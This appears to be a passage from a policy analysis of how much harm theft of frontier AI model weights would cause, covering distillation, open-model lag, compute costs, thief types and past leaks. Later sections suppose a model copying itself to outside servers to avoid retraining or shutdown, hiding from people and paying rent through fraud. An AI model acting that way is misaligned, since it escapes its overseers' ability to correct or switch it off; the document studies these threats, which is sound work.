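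Open models are catching up in ordinary work as well as in hacking, which is a small part of what customers pay for. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year.

Selling the file itself looks more promising. Banerjee imagines another state paying $100 million or more for it, but he doubts it is worth that much when open-weight models are a couple of months behind. He also assumes that only countries trying to build general AI would buy it. Offering the model publicly would risk exposure, because the developer could have trained it to respond to a secret passphrase and could try that phrase on any suspicious service. A gang might do better by threatening to publish the weights unless the developer paid.

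Low resale value is a good reason to expect fewer thefts by ordinary criminals, but it is weak evidence that a theft would be harmless, because a spy agency or terrorist group doesn't need to make a profit.

### Copying without breaking in

Rivals can already get some of a model's abilities through distillation. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and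 spread requests over pools of accounts to avoid usage limits. By mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step.

CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government likely knew. They work for a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't check most of their evidence, but the developers make similar claims. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of those may have been ordinary use by Alibaba's programmers, but even a tiny share of them would have exceeded Anthropic's 10,000-transcript threshold for a distillation attack.

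It is harder to say how much this helps. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's shortage of computing power should put it about 13 months behind, twice the lag of about six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as quadrupling the number of Chinese chips would. Together, these estimates may overstate the effect of distillation. If it accounts for the whole difference between 13 months and six and a half, Chinese researchers' own ideas contributed nothing, yet 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips.

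Sceptics can reasonably doubt that a company would attempt a difficult theft when it can get much of the benefit by buying subscriptions and distilling the model. Whether theft is still worth attempting depends on which capabilities distillation fails to copy.

### What distillation doesn't transfer

A model trained on another model's answers learns only from the questions that were asked, and it may be too small to learn everything the answers contain. The original developer's filters keep many of the most dangerous answers from reaching the copy. Developers can also hide a model's reasoning or, as the agencies advise, quietly give suspected copiers worse answers. Nobody outside the company can query an unreleased model.

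A thief with the weights has none of these problems. The thief could also distil the model more effectively than a customer could, because no one could close the thief's account for querying it too much. The thief could also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the text a customer sees.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But such models may not match American ones at hacking. The agencies say Moonshot used American models to improve its Kimi models at software engineering and mathematics. Yet Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did much worse than the best American models in *UK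 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

The testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated company network, they reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3.

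The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible, but fewer chips or less training on hacking could also explain it. Whatever the cause, anyone who had stolen a leading model would have had a far better hacking tool than any available to download that month.

The sceptics' case could also weaken if developers get better at preventing distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks that direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but that preventing companies from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder. If developers stopped most distillation, and the estimates above are roughly right, the Chinese lag could grow towards 13 months, and a stolen model would then stay ahead for about twice as long.

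### Models that nobody can download or rent

Another reply is that the lag is a poor guide to the models a thief would most want. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because leading developers don't always release their most capable models. AISI likewise warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

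Developers now restrict or withhold other models besides Mythos 5. In September 2026 OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Chinese developers have been less restrictive. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and then published them.

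Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Mythos 5 was only about four months old then, so the claim at rud.is that models like GLM-5.3 are as capable as Mythos 5 looks wrong, at least for hacking.

However, restricted abilities eventually spread. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, could work backwards from a security fix to an attack on people who hadn't installed it. The model built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to do something similar for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The tests weren't identical, but an ability that stood out in a restricted model in the spring was available to everyone by the autumn.

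### What defenders can do with a few months

A theft can do harm even when the lag is short, if defenders are using those months to fix security bugs. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it got access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A thief who had taken the model at the start of April could have searched for the same bugs before they were fixed.

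In a case like this, most of the damage would come in the first few weeks, so counting the months until an open-weight model catches up with the stolen one understates the harm. A lead of the same length would matter much less a year later, after the repairs.

The blogger jyn argues that the hard part of dealing with software flaws is now getting fixes onto everyone's machines, and that cheap, capable open-weight models mean time is running out. Epoch AI's experiment supports this, because GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The head start is probably most valuable to organisations that install updates quickly, and less so to a small hospital with old equipment.

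### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and open-weight developers seem to do so more. One 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks put the open-weight lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of the difference could come from faults at the outside companies that often run open models for private tests, but Epoch AI also thinks open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. The difference matters for a theft because a model stolen on the day of its release would keep its advantage for three months if the lag is 4 months, and for nine if it is 10.

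The sceptics' most convincing numbers don't cover biological weapons, the harm that worries many people most. None of the four estimates in the table separately measures help with them, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

### How the argument applies to each harm

The view that theft adds little is mostly right for ordinary cybercrime. Within weeks of the release of the open model GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes. A stolen model would give some extra help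 to attackers facing well-defended targets, especially just after a jump in what AI models can do.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons. The lag estimates don't show when an open-weight model will offer well-resourced groups as much help as Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could. If a group used stolen weights to start a pandemic before then, the theft would have done great harm, even if a free model could have given the group the same help a year later.

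How much a theft would speed up the race depends largely on which model the thief takes. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months. American developers therefore already assume that China is close behind, and the theft of a released model would end a lead they never expected to keep for long. But the sceptics' argument mostly fails for an unreleased model with a high research multiplier, because a rival can't rent or distil it.

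The sceptical case seems strongest for self-replication. Open-weight models have already copied themselves from machine to machine in easy tests, and anybody can run one. Theft could still matter if a stolen model were the first that could survive determined efforts to remove it, because defenders would lose months of preparation. But once an open-weight model could do the same, thousands of people could release it, and protecting the original weights would no longer prevent much.

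## How much computing power each harm needs

Someone who steals model weights has to run them on computers other than the developer's, and the number needed depends on what they plan to do. A terrorist cell might ask a stolen model a few hundred questions, while a state might want tens of thousands of copies doing research around the clock.

Developers rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so the estimates below use an open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, as a stand-in. The French company Mistral AI published the model's weights on 29 October 2026. The model has 1.05 trillion weights, but according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it uses only about 52 billion of them for each token. It contains 128 specialised parts called experts, and each token passes through four of them and one shared expert.

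Large 4 is much less capable than frontier models. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than its preview version on a general index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, and a closed frontier model could be larger.

### Fitting the model onto chips

The chips that run a model normally have to hold all of its weights in memory, including the ones a particular token doesn't use. At one byte per weight, Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, and the weights barely fit.

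Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the published file that stores weights in half a byte each at about 610 gigabytes, too large for four H200s, which hold 564. Half a byte for every weight should come to only 525 gigabytes, which would fit. Mistral asks for four of NVIDIA's newer B200 or B300 chips instead of H200s. Four B200s hold about 715 gigabytes, half the 1.43 terabytes that Vultr's *dynamo executive summary* gives for a server with eight.

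The spare memory matters because a model also stores information about every token in each conversation it is handling. The table assumes 70 kilobytes per token, roughly what the older DeepSeek-V3 needs, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes. The per-token figure for Large 4 could be quite different.

| Chips and size of weights | Memory left over | Conversations of 100,000 tokens at once | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
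|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s, one byte | 78 GB | 11 | $43 | $31,100 |
| Four B200s, half a byte | 105 GB | 15 | $38 | $27,400 |
| Eight B200s, half a byte | 820 GB | 117 | $76 | $54,800 |

The H200 rent is based on the $5.40 per chip-hour that the cloud company Nebius has charged since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The B200 rent is based on the $9.52 reported for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Nebius charged $8.50 for the B200, so these prices are only a rough guide.

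Counting only the calculations greatly understates the hardware needed to run a model. For each token, a model does about two operations per weight in use, a multiplication and an addition, so Large 4 does about 104 billion operations per token. An H200 can do nearly 2,000 trillion simple operations a second. (NVIDIA's headline figure is twice that, but relies on skipping some of the calculations.) In theory, eight H200s could therefore produce about 150,000 tokens a second.

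In practice, the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. An H200 can read its whole memory about 34 times a second. When several people use the model at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips may have to read nearly everything in memory to give each person one more token. Each person then gets at most about 34 tokens a second, and the total depends on how many conversations fit in memory. With 11 conversations, the total is under 400 tokens a second, a tiny fraction of the theoretical figure.

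*Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a guide from the makers of the popular program vLLM, covers the hardware for running another Mistral model. It says the model's weights fit on a single B200 GPU but leave little room for long conversations. The eight H200s it recommends provide that room, with more than eight times as much memory as the weights need.

### A small group or a criminal gang

A group that wanted help with a weapon could rent four B200s for 100 hours for about $3,800. If the stolen model were ten times the size of Large 4, it would need at least 35 of these chips. Renting 40 for the same time would cost about $38,000. Aum Shinrikyo could easily have afforded that, but money would have been much less help with its problems in the laboratory.

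The group might not need a data centre. Lautier reports that the company Unsloth has compressed Large 4 into files of 302 to 378 gigabytes, small enough for a Mac Studio desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses at that size, and small errors could matter a great deal in a laboratory protocol.

Running a model for one person is very inefficient. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a price of $2.10 per million output tokens. Tom's Hardware reports that the preview runs at 116 tokens a second on Mistral's own service. If a thief's four chips were equally fast with a single user, a million tokens would cost about $91 in rent, more than 40 times Mistral's price. But a million tokens is around 750,000 words, probably more advice than a small group would have time to read.

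Hacking uses more tokens, because an agent keeps reading its own notes and the results of its commands. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated company network. That would cost at most $210 at Mistral's prices, so a gang could make one attempt against each of 300 organisations for up to $63,000. The gang would pay more on its own rented chips unless it kept them busy, and a frontier model would cost more than Large 4. A successful ransom demand could still easily cover the bill.

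Mass surveillance is also affordable for a government. Suppose 100 million people each write 1,000 tokens of messages a day. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens for Large 4, so having the model read every message would cost $70,000 a day, or about $26 million a year, plus a little for the reports it writes.

### A state with 30,000 research agents

A state that wanted to speed up its AI research would run many agents at once. Suppose it ran 30,000 agents, about 25 times as many as took part in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If each agent keeps 100,000 tokens in memory, a server with eight B200 chips can run 117 agents. The state would need about 256 servers, or 2,050 chips, which would cost about $170 million a year to rent.

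The state might need more chips than this. When Mistral AI compressed its earlier Large 3 model to half a byte per weight, it did worse on contexts above 64,000 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*. Research agents often need long contexts, so the state might prefer a full byte per weight. It could then fit only 54 agents on a server and would need about 4,400 chips.

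The requirement could also be much lower. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 NVL72 system can run Large 3 at more than five million tokens a second per megawatt of electricity, with each user getting 40 tokens a second. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need about a quarter of a megawatt, or two cabinets of 72 chips each. This is a vendor's best case for a smaller model, and the agents would have much shorter contexts. But it shows that skilled engineers can save a lot of hardware by spreading one copy of the weights over many chips.

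The number of tokens an agent needs also varies. Tom's Hardware reports that the preview of Large 4 used 200 million output tokens on a set of tests, while the median model used 81 million. A stolen model that used as many tokens as Large 4 would need more than twice the median model's computing to do the same work, even if each token took the same amount.

Even the higher estimate is within reach of a large company, let alone a state. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers took suitcases full of hard drives holding training data to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. If each server had eight chips, they rented about 2,400 chips, close to the 2,050-chip estimate. A state would probably keep stolen weights out of a foreign company's data centre, but it could move its other computing work abroad and use its own chips for the stolen model.

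### Why research also needs experiments

AI researchers need the same scarce chips to test their ideas. They might train several small models to compare two training methods, then repeat the comparison at a larger size because many methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training, and that only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training of released models. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of this spending but not the chips needed to run further experiments.

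A single training run can need more chips than the agents do. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips for roughly two months, according to Tom's Hardware. Renting that many chips for that long would cost about $53 million at November's price for a B200. To train a similar model, the state in the example would need those chips as well as 2,050 for its agents, and the model would trail several free ones.

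A shortage of chips also reduces how much a stolen model speeds up research. Suppose a developer needs one week of thinking and programming to prepare an experiment and one week to run it. A new model makes the preparation ten times as fast. A thief with a quarter of the developer's chips still takes four weeks to run the same experiment, and a thief with a sixteenth takes 16 weeks.

| Who is doing the research | Weeks per result without the model | Weeks per result with it | Speedup |
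|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| A thief with a quarter of the chips | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.1 + 4 = 4.1 | 1.2 times |
| A thief with a sixteenth of the chips | 1 + 16 = 17 | 0.1 + 16 = 16.1 | 1.1 times |

If preparation takes *p* weeks, the experiment takes *e* weeks and the model makes preparation *m* times as fast, the overall speedup is (*p* + *e*) / (*p*/*m* + *e*). As *e* grows, the speedup approaches 1, however good the model is. This is one reason a thief might get only a partial benefit in the earlier example of a six-month lead.

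The calculation understates the thief's gain in one respect. Researchers with few chips choose smaller experiments and think harder about which ones to run, and a good model could help with both. If a stolen model halved the computing each experiment needed, the thief with a quarter of the chips would take 2.1 weeks per result instead of five, a speedup of 2.4 times. How much a theft accelerates a rival with few chips therefore depends on how good the model is at choosing experiments, which is much harder to measure than how well it programs.

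### How far behind China is in computing power

80,000 Hours says the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. The US manufactures about 50 times as much. China can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

China narrows the gap by using American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million NVIDIA graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others, but the largest source is chips rented abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. American rules stop NVIDIA from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from renting them.

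A Chinese national project would trail a single American developer by less than the 16-fold gap between the two countries. If five developers shared all American computing power equally, each would have about three times as much as China. In that case, a Chinese government project that used most of the country's chips would be closer to the thief with a quarter of the chips than to the one with a sixteenth. But Chinese companies would lose chips they need to serve their own customers.

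The shortage of computing power makes weights more attractive to steal, because the most expensive computing has already been done, but it also makes them less useful once stolen. China could use a stolen model for espionage or hacking almost immediately, since neither needs large experiments. Using it to overtake the United States in AI research would be much harder.

### Copies that have to pay rent

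A self-replicating model has to find new computers for every copy. Each copy of Large 4 would need four B200 GPUs, which rent for about $914 a day, compared with $24 to $48 for the small Qwen model that copied itself across four countries. At that rate, each copy of Large 4 would have to earn about $334,000 a year to cover the rental.

METR estimated that rogue AI systems could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from email fraud. With $300 million a year, they could rent enough chips to run about 900 copies of Large 4. Each copy could run perhaps 15 agents with long contexts, for a total of about 13,500 agents. That would be a serious criminal organisation, but it is near the bottom of METR's range of thousands to millions of human-equivalents.

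Having to pay rent would also slow the copies' growth. Suppose each copy earns $1,500 a day, has $586 left after rent, and must pay a month's rent in advance to start another copy. It would need about 47 days to save enough, whereas each copy in the Qwen experiment needed less than an hour to replicate. Investigators would therefore have weeks to trace the payments before the number of copies doubled again.

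Breaking into machines would avoid the rent, but the half-byte file would fill at least 20 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. The cards would need very fast connections to work together. Sending the file over a connection of one gigabit a second would take 81 minutes.

### If running models becomes cheaper

At current prices, a shortage of computing power restricts self-replication most. It is a weaker limit on AI research in a state with few chips, and it does very little to stop a small group seeking advice or a gang breaking into computers.

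Chips became more expensive to rent in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Rogue copies would have to outbid businesses for the same chips, so a boom in legitimate AI use makes self-replication harder.

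Smaller models, however, are lowering costs. Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on the index, compared with 38 for the Large 4 preview, although it has less than a third as many weights and uses about a third as many for each token. At half a byte per weight, it would take up about 160 gigabytes and fit comfortably on two B200s, which would halve the rent for a copy. If the cost of running a model of a given ability halved every year, a copy that costs $914 a day now would cost about $114 after three years.

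A stolen model doesn't get smaller when other people develop more efficient ones. Its holder can compress it, which weakens its abilities somewhat, or wait for cheaper chips, but people who use newer, smaller models get most of the savings. Some of those models will be open-weight, so cheaper computing would make self-replication more likely without making it depend more on theft. Theft would matter more if the thief used a frontier model to train a small one with the same dangerous abilities, because the small model could spread to machines that couldn't run the original.

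## Who steals, how far copies spread and whether a theft can be undone

Whether anyone would train and release such a small model depends on who stole the original. A government would probably keep both models to itself, whereas an activist who wants everyone to have AI would publish them. RAND ranks attackers by how well they can break in, but two equally skilled attackers may use the same stolen weights very differently.

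| Thief | What the thief wants | Would the copy stay secret? | Harm that probably comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Better spying, hacking and AI research | Yes, for as long as possible | Espionage and cyberattacks, then a faster race |
| Criminal group | Money | Until publishing it, or threatening to, pays better | Break-ins, fraud and extortion |
| Ideological leaker | Public access to the model | No | Misuse by many people, mostly hacking |
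| Insider | Money, a better job or any of the aims above | At least until the handover | Depends on who receives the copy |
| The model itself | Perhaps to finish a task or avoid retraining | Probably, if it can manage it | Nobody can switch the copy off |

### What each thief would do

A state gains most from a theft that its victim doesn't know about. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background checks on federal staff. Publishing the records would have gained China very little. It could instead look for American diplomats who should have had a file but didn't, which suggested that they worked for the CIA. The United States had to withdraw officers from several countries.

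A state that stole a model would have reasons not to publish it. Banerjee points out that it would damage the state's diplomatic relations if the world learned of the theft, and publication would also give the model to the state's other rivals. Developers evidently take the threat of theft seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

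Criminals have found it easier to hijack a model that someone else is running than to steal its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy AI service. The tool searches the internet for unprotected models and has them break into other computers, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners. It can run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner pays for the computing, whereas a gang that stole weights would have to pay more than $27,000 a month to run even a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

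A gang might make more from extortion. Ladish cites Lapsus$ as an example of a capable group with no state behind it. Lapsus$ got into Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022 by tricking people, and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of Nvidia's data, roughly the size of Large 4. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, and it did publish some. A group like that would probably keep stolen weights secret for weeks rather than years.

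An ideological leaker needs no chips, because other people supply them. A hosting company willing to serve a stolen model could run it for thousands of customers at once, who would pay by the token instead of each renting a server. Banerjee thinks activists are very unlikely to manage such a theft unless hacking becomes much easier than defence. That possibility now looks less remote. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the company's main store of code, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

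When an insider steals model weights, the harm depends on who gets the copy. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven, but someone with those connections could pass weights to a well-funded company that has no frontier model.

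A model that copied itself to an outside server would have good reason to hide, since people who noticed the copy would try to shut it down. It would also have to manage the later stages of replication, such as paying for computers. If it failed at those, the copy would remain an inactive file on somebody else's server, where a person could find it.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the files to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people could still get the files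 easily.

By the middle of March, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta about the danger of fraud and other abuse, but nobody has publicly traced a serious attack to the leaked files. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

The LLaMA leak suggests that restrictions on a file don't last long once many outsiders have it. It is poor evidence about how much harm the theft of a frontier model would do. LLaMA was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released 11 days after the leak, and all the LLaMA models together took up only about 220 gigabytes. Developers of the leading closed models also don't send their weights to researchers who apply for them.

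The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of one of Mistral's closed models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but didn't demand the model's removal. Other users had already begun making their own versions.

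Mistral's relaxed response is weak evidence of what would happen with a more dangerous model, because Mistral had better models by then and publishes many of its weights anyway. The case is better evidence that a developer can recognise a public copy within days, even if it can't get the copy back.

Some volunteers are trying to keep published models from disappearing. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only site where people store open-weight models and share them over BitTorrent. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that nobody else is sharing. At the end of November 2026 the site listed 33 items, including 23 models with their refusals removed. All the originals were still on Hugging Face, so nobody had yet needed the archive. The 33 items totaled about 936 gigabytes, less than Mistral Large 4 alone at one byte per weight. A frontier model would therefore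 be a burden for these volunteers, though a few of them could keep it available.

### EternalBlue

The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu seem to have hurt very few people. EternalBlue, a stolen hacking tool, gives a better idea of what can happen when a state loses something dangerous. It used a flaw in Windows to take over computers across a network without their users doing anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it.

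| Date in 2017 | What happened | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft released a fix for the flaw | |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | |
| 12 May | WannaCry, which the US and UK blamed on North Korea, began infecting more than 200,000 computers | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| 27 June | NotPetya, which they blamed on the Russian military, hit Ukraine and spread abroad | About $10 billion |

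WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It led England's health service to cancel about 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the service at £92 million. NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It shut down much of the shipping company Maersk and badly damaged the drug maker Merck.

The NSA had every reason to keep its hacking tool EternalBlue secret, but it still lost it. The Shadow Brokers published the tool, and North Korea seems to have simply used the published copy in WannaCry 28 days later. This is the best reason to worry that a model stolen by a state could then be stolen again or leaked.

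NotPetya would probably have done a lot of damage even if EternalBlue had not leaked, because it could also spread by using stolen passwords, which worked even on computers with Microsoft's fix. WannaCry relied on EternalBlue much more heavily.

Frontier weights differ from EternalBlue in two ways that affect how far they would spread. EternalBlue was small and ran on ordinary computers, while a large model needs a server full of expensive chips. Hackers also expose a tool when they use it. Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had been using versions of other NSA tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers released them, perhaps after reconstructing them from an attack they had observed. A state can use a stolen model without sending the weights anywhere, because its targets receive only the emails or programs the model writes.

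On the other hand, Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but no single patch would stop a stolen model that keeps finding new flaws. A stolen model would therefore probably take longer than EternalBlue did to cause a worldwide attack, but defenders would probably have to cope with it for longer.

### No confirmed theft so far

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The Mistral leak comes closest, but that model was old and Mistral had already shared it with customers. NDTV, carrying a Reuters investigation, describes several other breaches at leading developers:

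| When | What happened | What the person got |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An outsider hacked OpenAI | Details about GPT-4; OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide chat channels |
| Before March 2024 | A Google employee stole documents | Thousands of confidential pages about AI technology |
| July 2026 | Hacktron AI's researchers broke into OpenAI accounts | Access to the main code store and other internal systems |
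| September 2026 | An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked Anthropic | Chat channels about sensitive model details, by its own account; Anthropic mentions only contact details and basic account records |

OpenAI says its main code store doesn't contain model weights. It said it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took any weights, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). These are the company's own statements, and companies don't always disclose breaches promptly. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it.

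The lack of any confirmed theft is quite good evidence that no activist has published a leading model, but almost no evidence about whether states have stolen one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If such a theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of confirmation should lower the estimate to about 28%. If the same person started with a 30% chance of a theft by a leaker, and such a theft would become public 90% of the time, that estimate should fall to about 4%. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights, though that was a guess.

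### Noticing a theft and naming the thief

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer has to notice the copying. Ladish says that most intrusions by states go undetected, citing leaked NSA records that name many targets whose intrusions never became public. This evidence probably exaggerates how many victims missed the intrusion, since some may have noticed and kept quiet, which would still leave everyone else unaware.

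A sudden improvement in a rival's models could raise suspicion of theft, but it would be weak evidence. Distillation can also make one company's model answer like another's, so an American developer that recognised its own model's patterns in a Chinese model's answers couldn't tell from those answers alone whether somebody had stolen the weights.

A published file is much easier to recognise, because the developer can compare it with the original weights. Removing a model's refusals changes the weights only slightly, so an edited copy should still match closely. If a seller offers access to the model but keeps the file hidden, the developer can try a secret passphrase of the kind Banerjee describes. A careful thief could avoid both checks by training a new model on the stolen model's answers and selling the new one.

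Recognising a stolen model doesn't identify the thief. Ten years after the Shadow Brokers appeared, nobody has publicly established who they were. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. The attack on Hugging Face took only days to explain, mostly because OpenAI came forward, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. A thief running a stolen copy would be very unlikely to come forward, and a government can't raid or bargain with somebody it hasn't identified.

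### Why nobody can be sure a copy is gone

Even a thief who wanted to give the weights back would have trouble proving that no copies remained. This is a large part of the argument in Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from August about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. His reasoning about escaped weights goes roughly like this:

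1. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, so governments could monitor the relatively few data centres large enough to do it.
2. The finished model can run on a few chips.
3. Once somebody outside official control has a dangerous model, governments have to watch small groups of chips as well as large data centres.
4. Deleting a known copy doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can verify that it was the last one.

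A government looking for a training run on 10,000 chips has one large target, but the same chips would make 2,500 groups of four, each big enough to run a model like Mistral Large 4.

Barnett thinks deletion is hard to verify even for the developer's own copies. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many versions along the way, and a developer could secretly keep one. A ransomware case gives his point some practical support. When British police and their partners seized the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found stolen data from victims who had paid to have it deleted.

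He rates the release of a "catastrophically dangerous" model as almost impossible to reverse, and he treats covert theft the same way in his discussion. By contrast, he thinks governments could reverse a refusal to allow international inspections. The ratings are his own judgements, but the one for released models is hard to dispute, given what happened with LLaMA.

Barnett's conclusion applies only to "catastrophically dangerous" models, which he defines as those that could cause large-scale harm, could substantially help to build a model that would, or could be modified to do either. He thinks existing models don't qualify, so stealing one today wouldn't end governments' chance to restrain AI. That judgement could soon be out of date, because Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Barnett warns that nobody knows how to tell in advance when a model will meet his definition.

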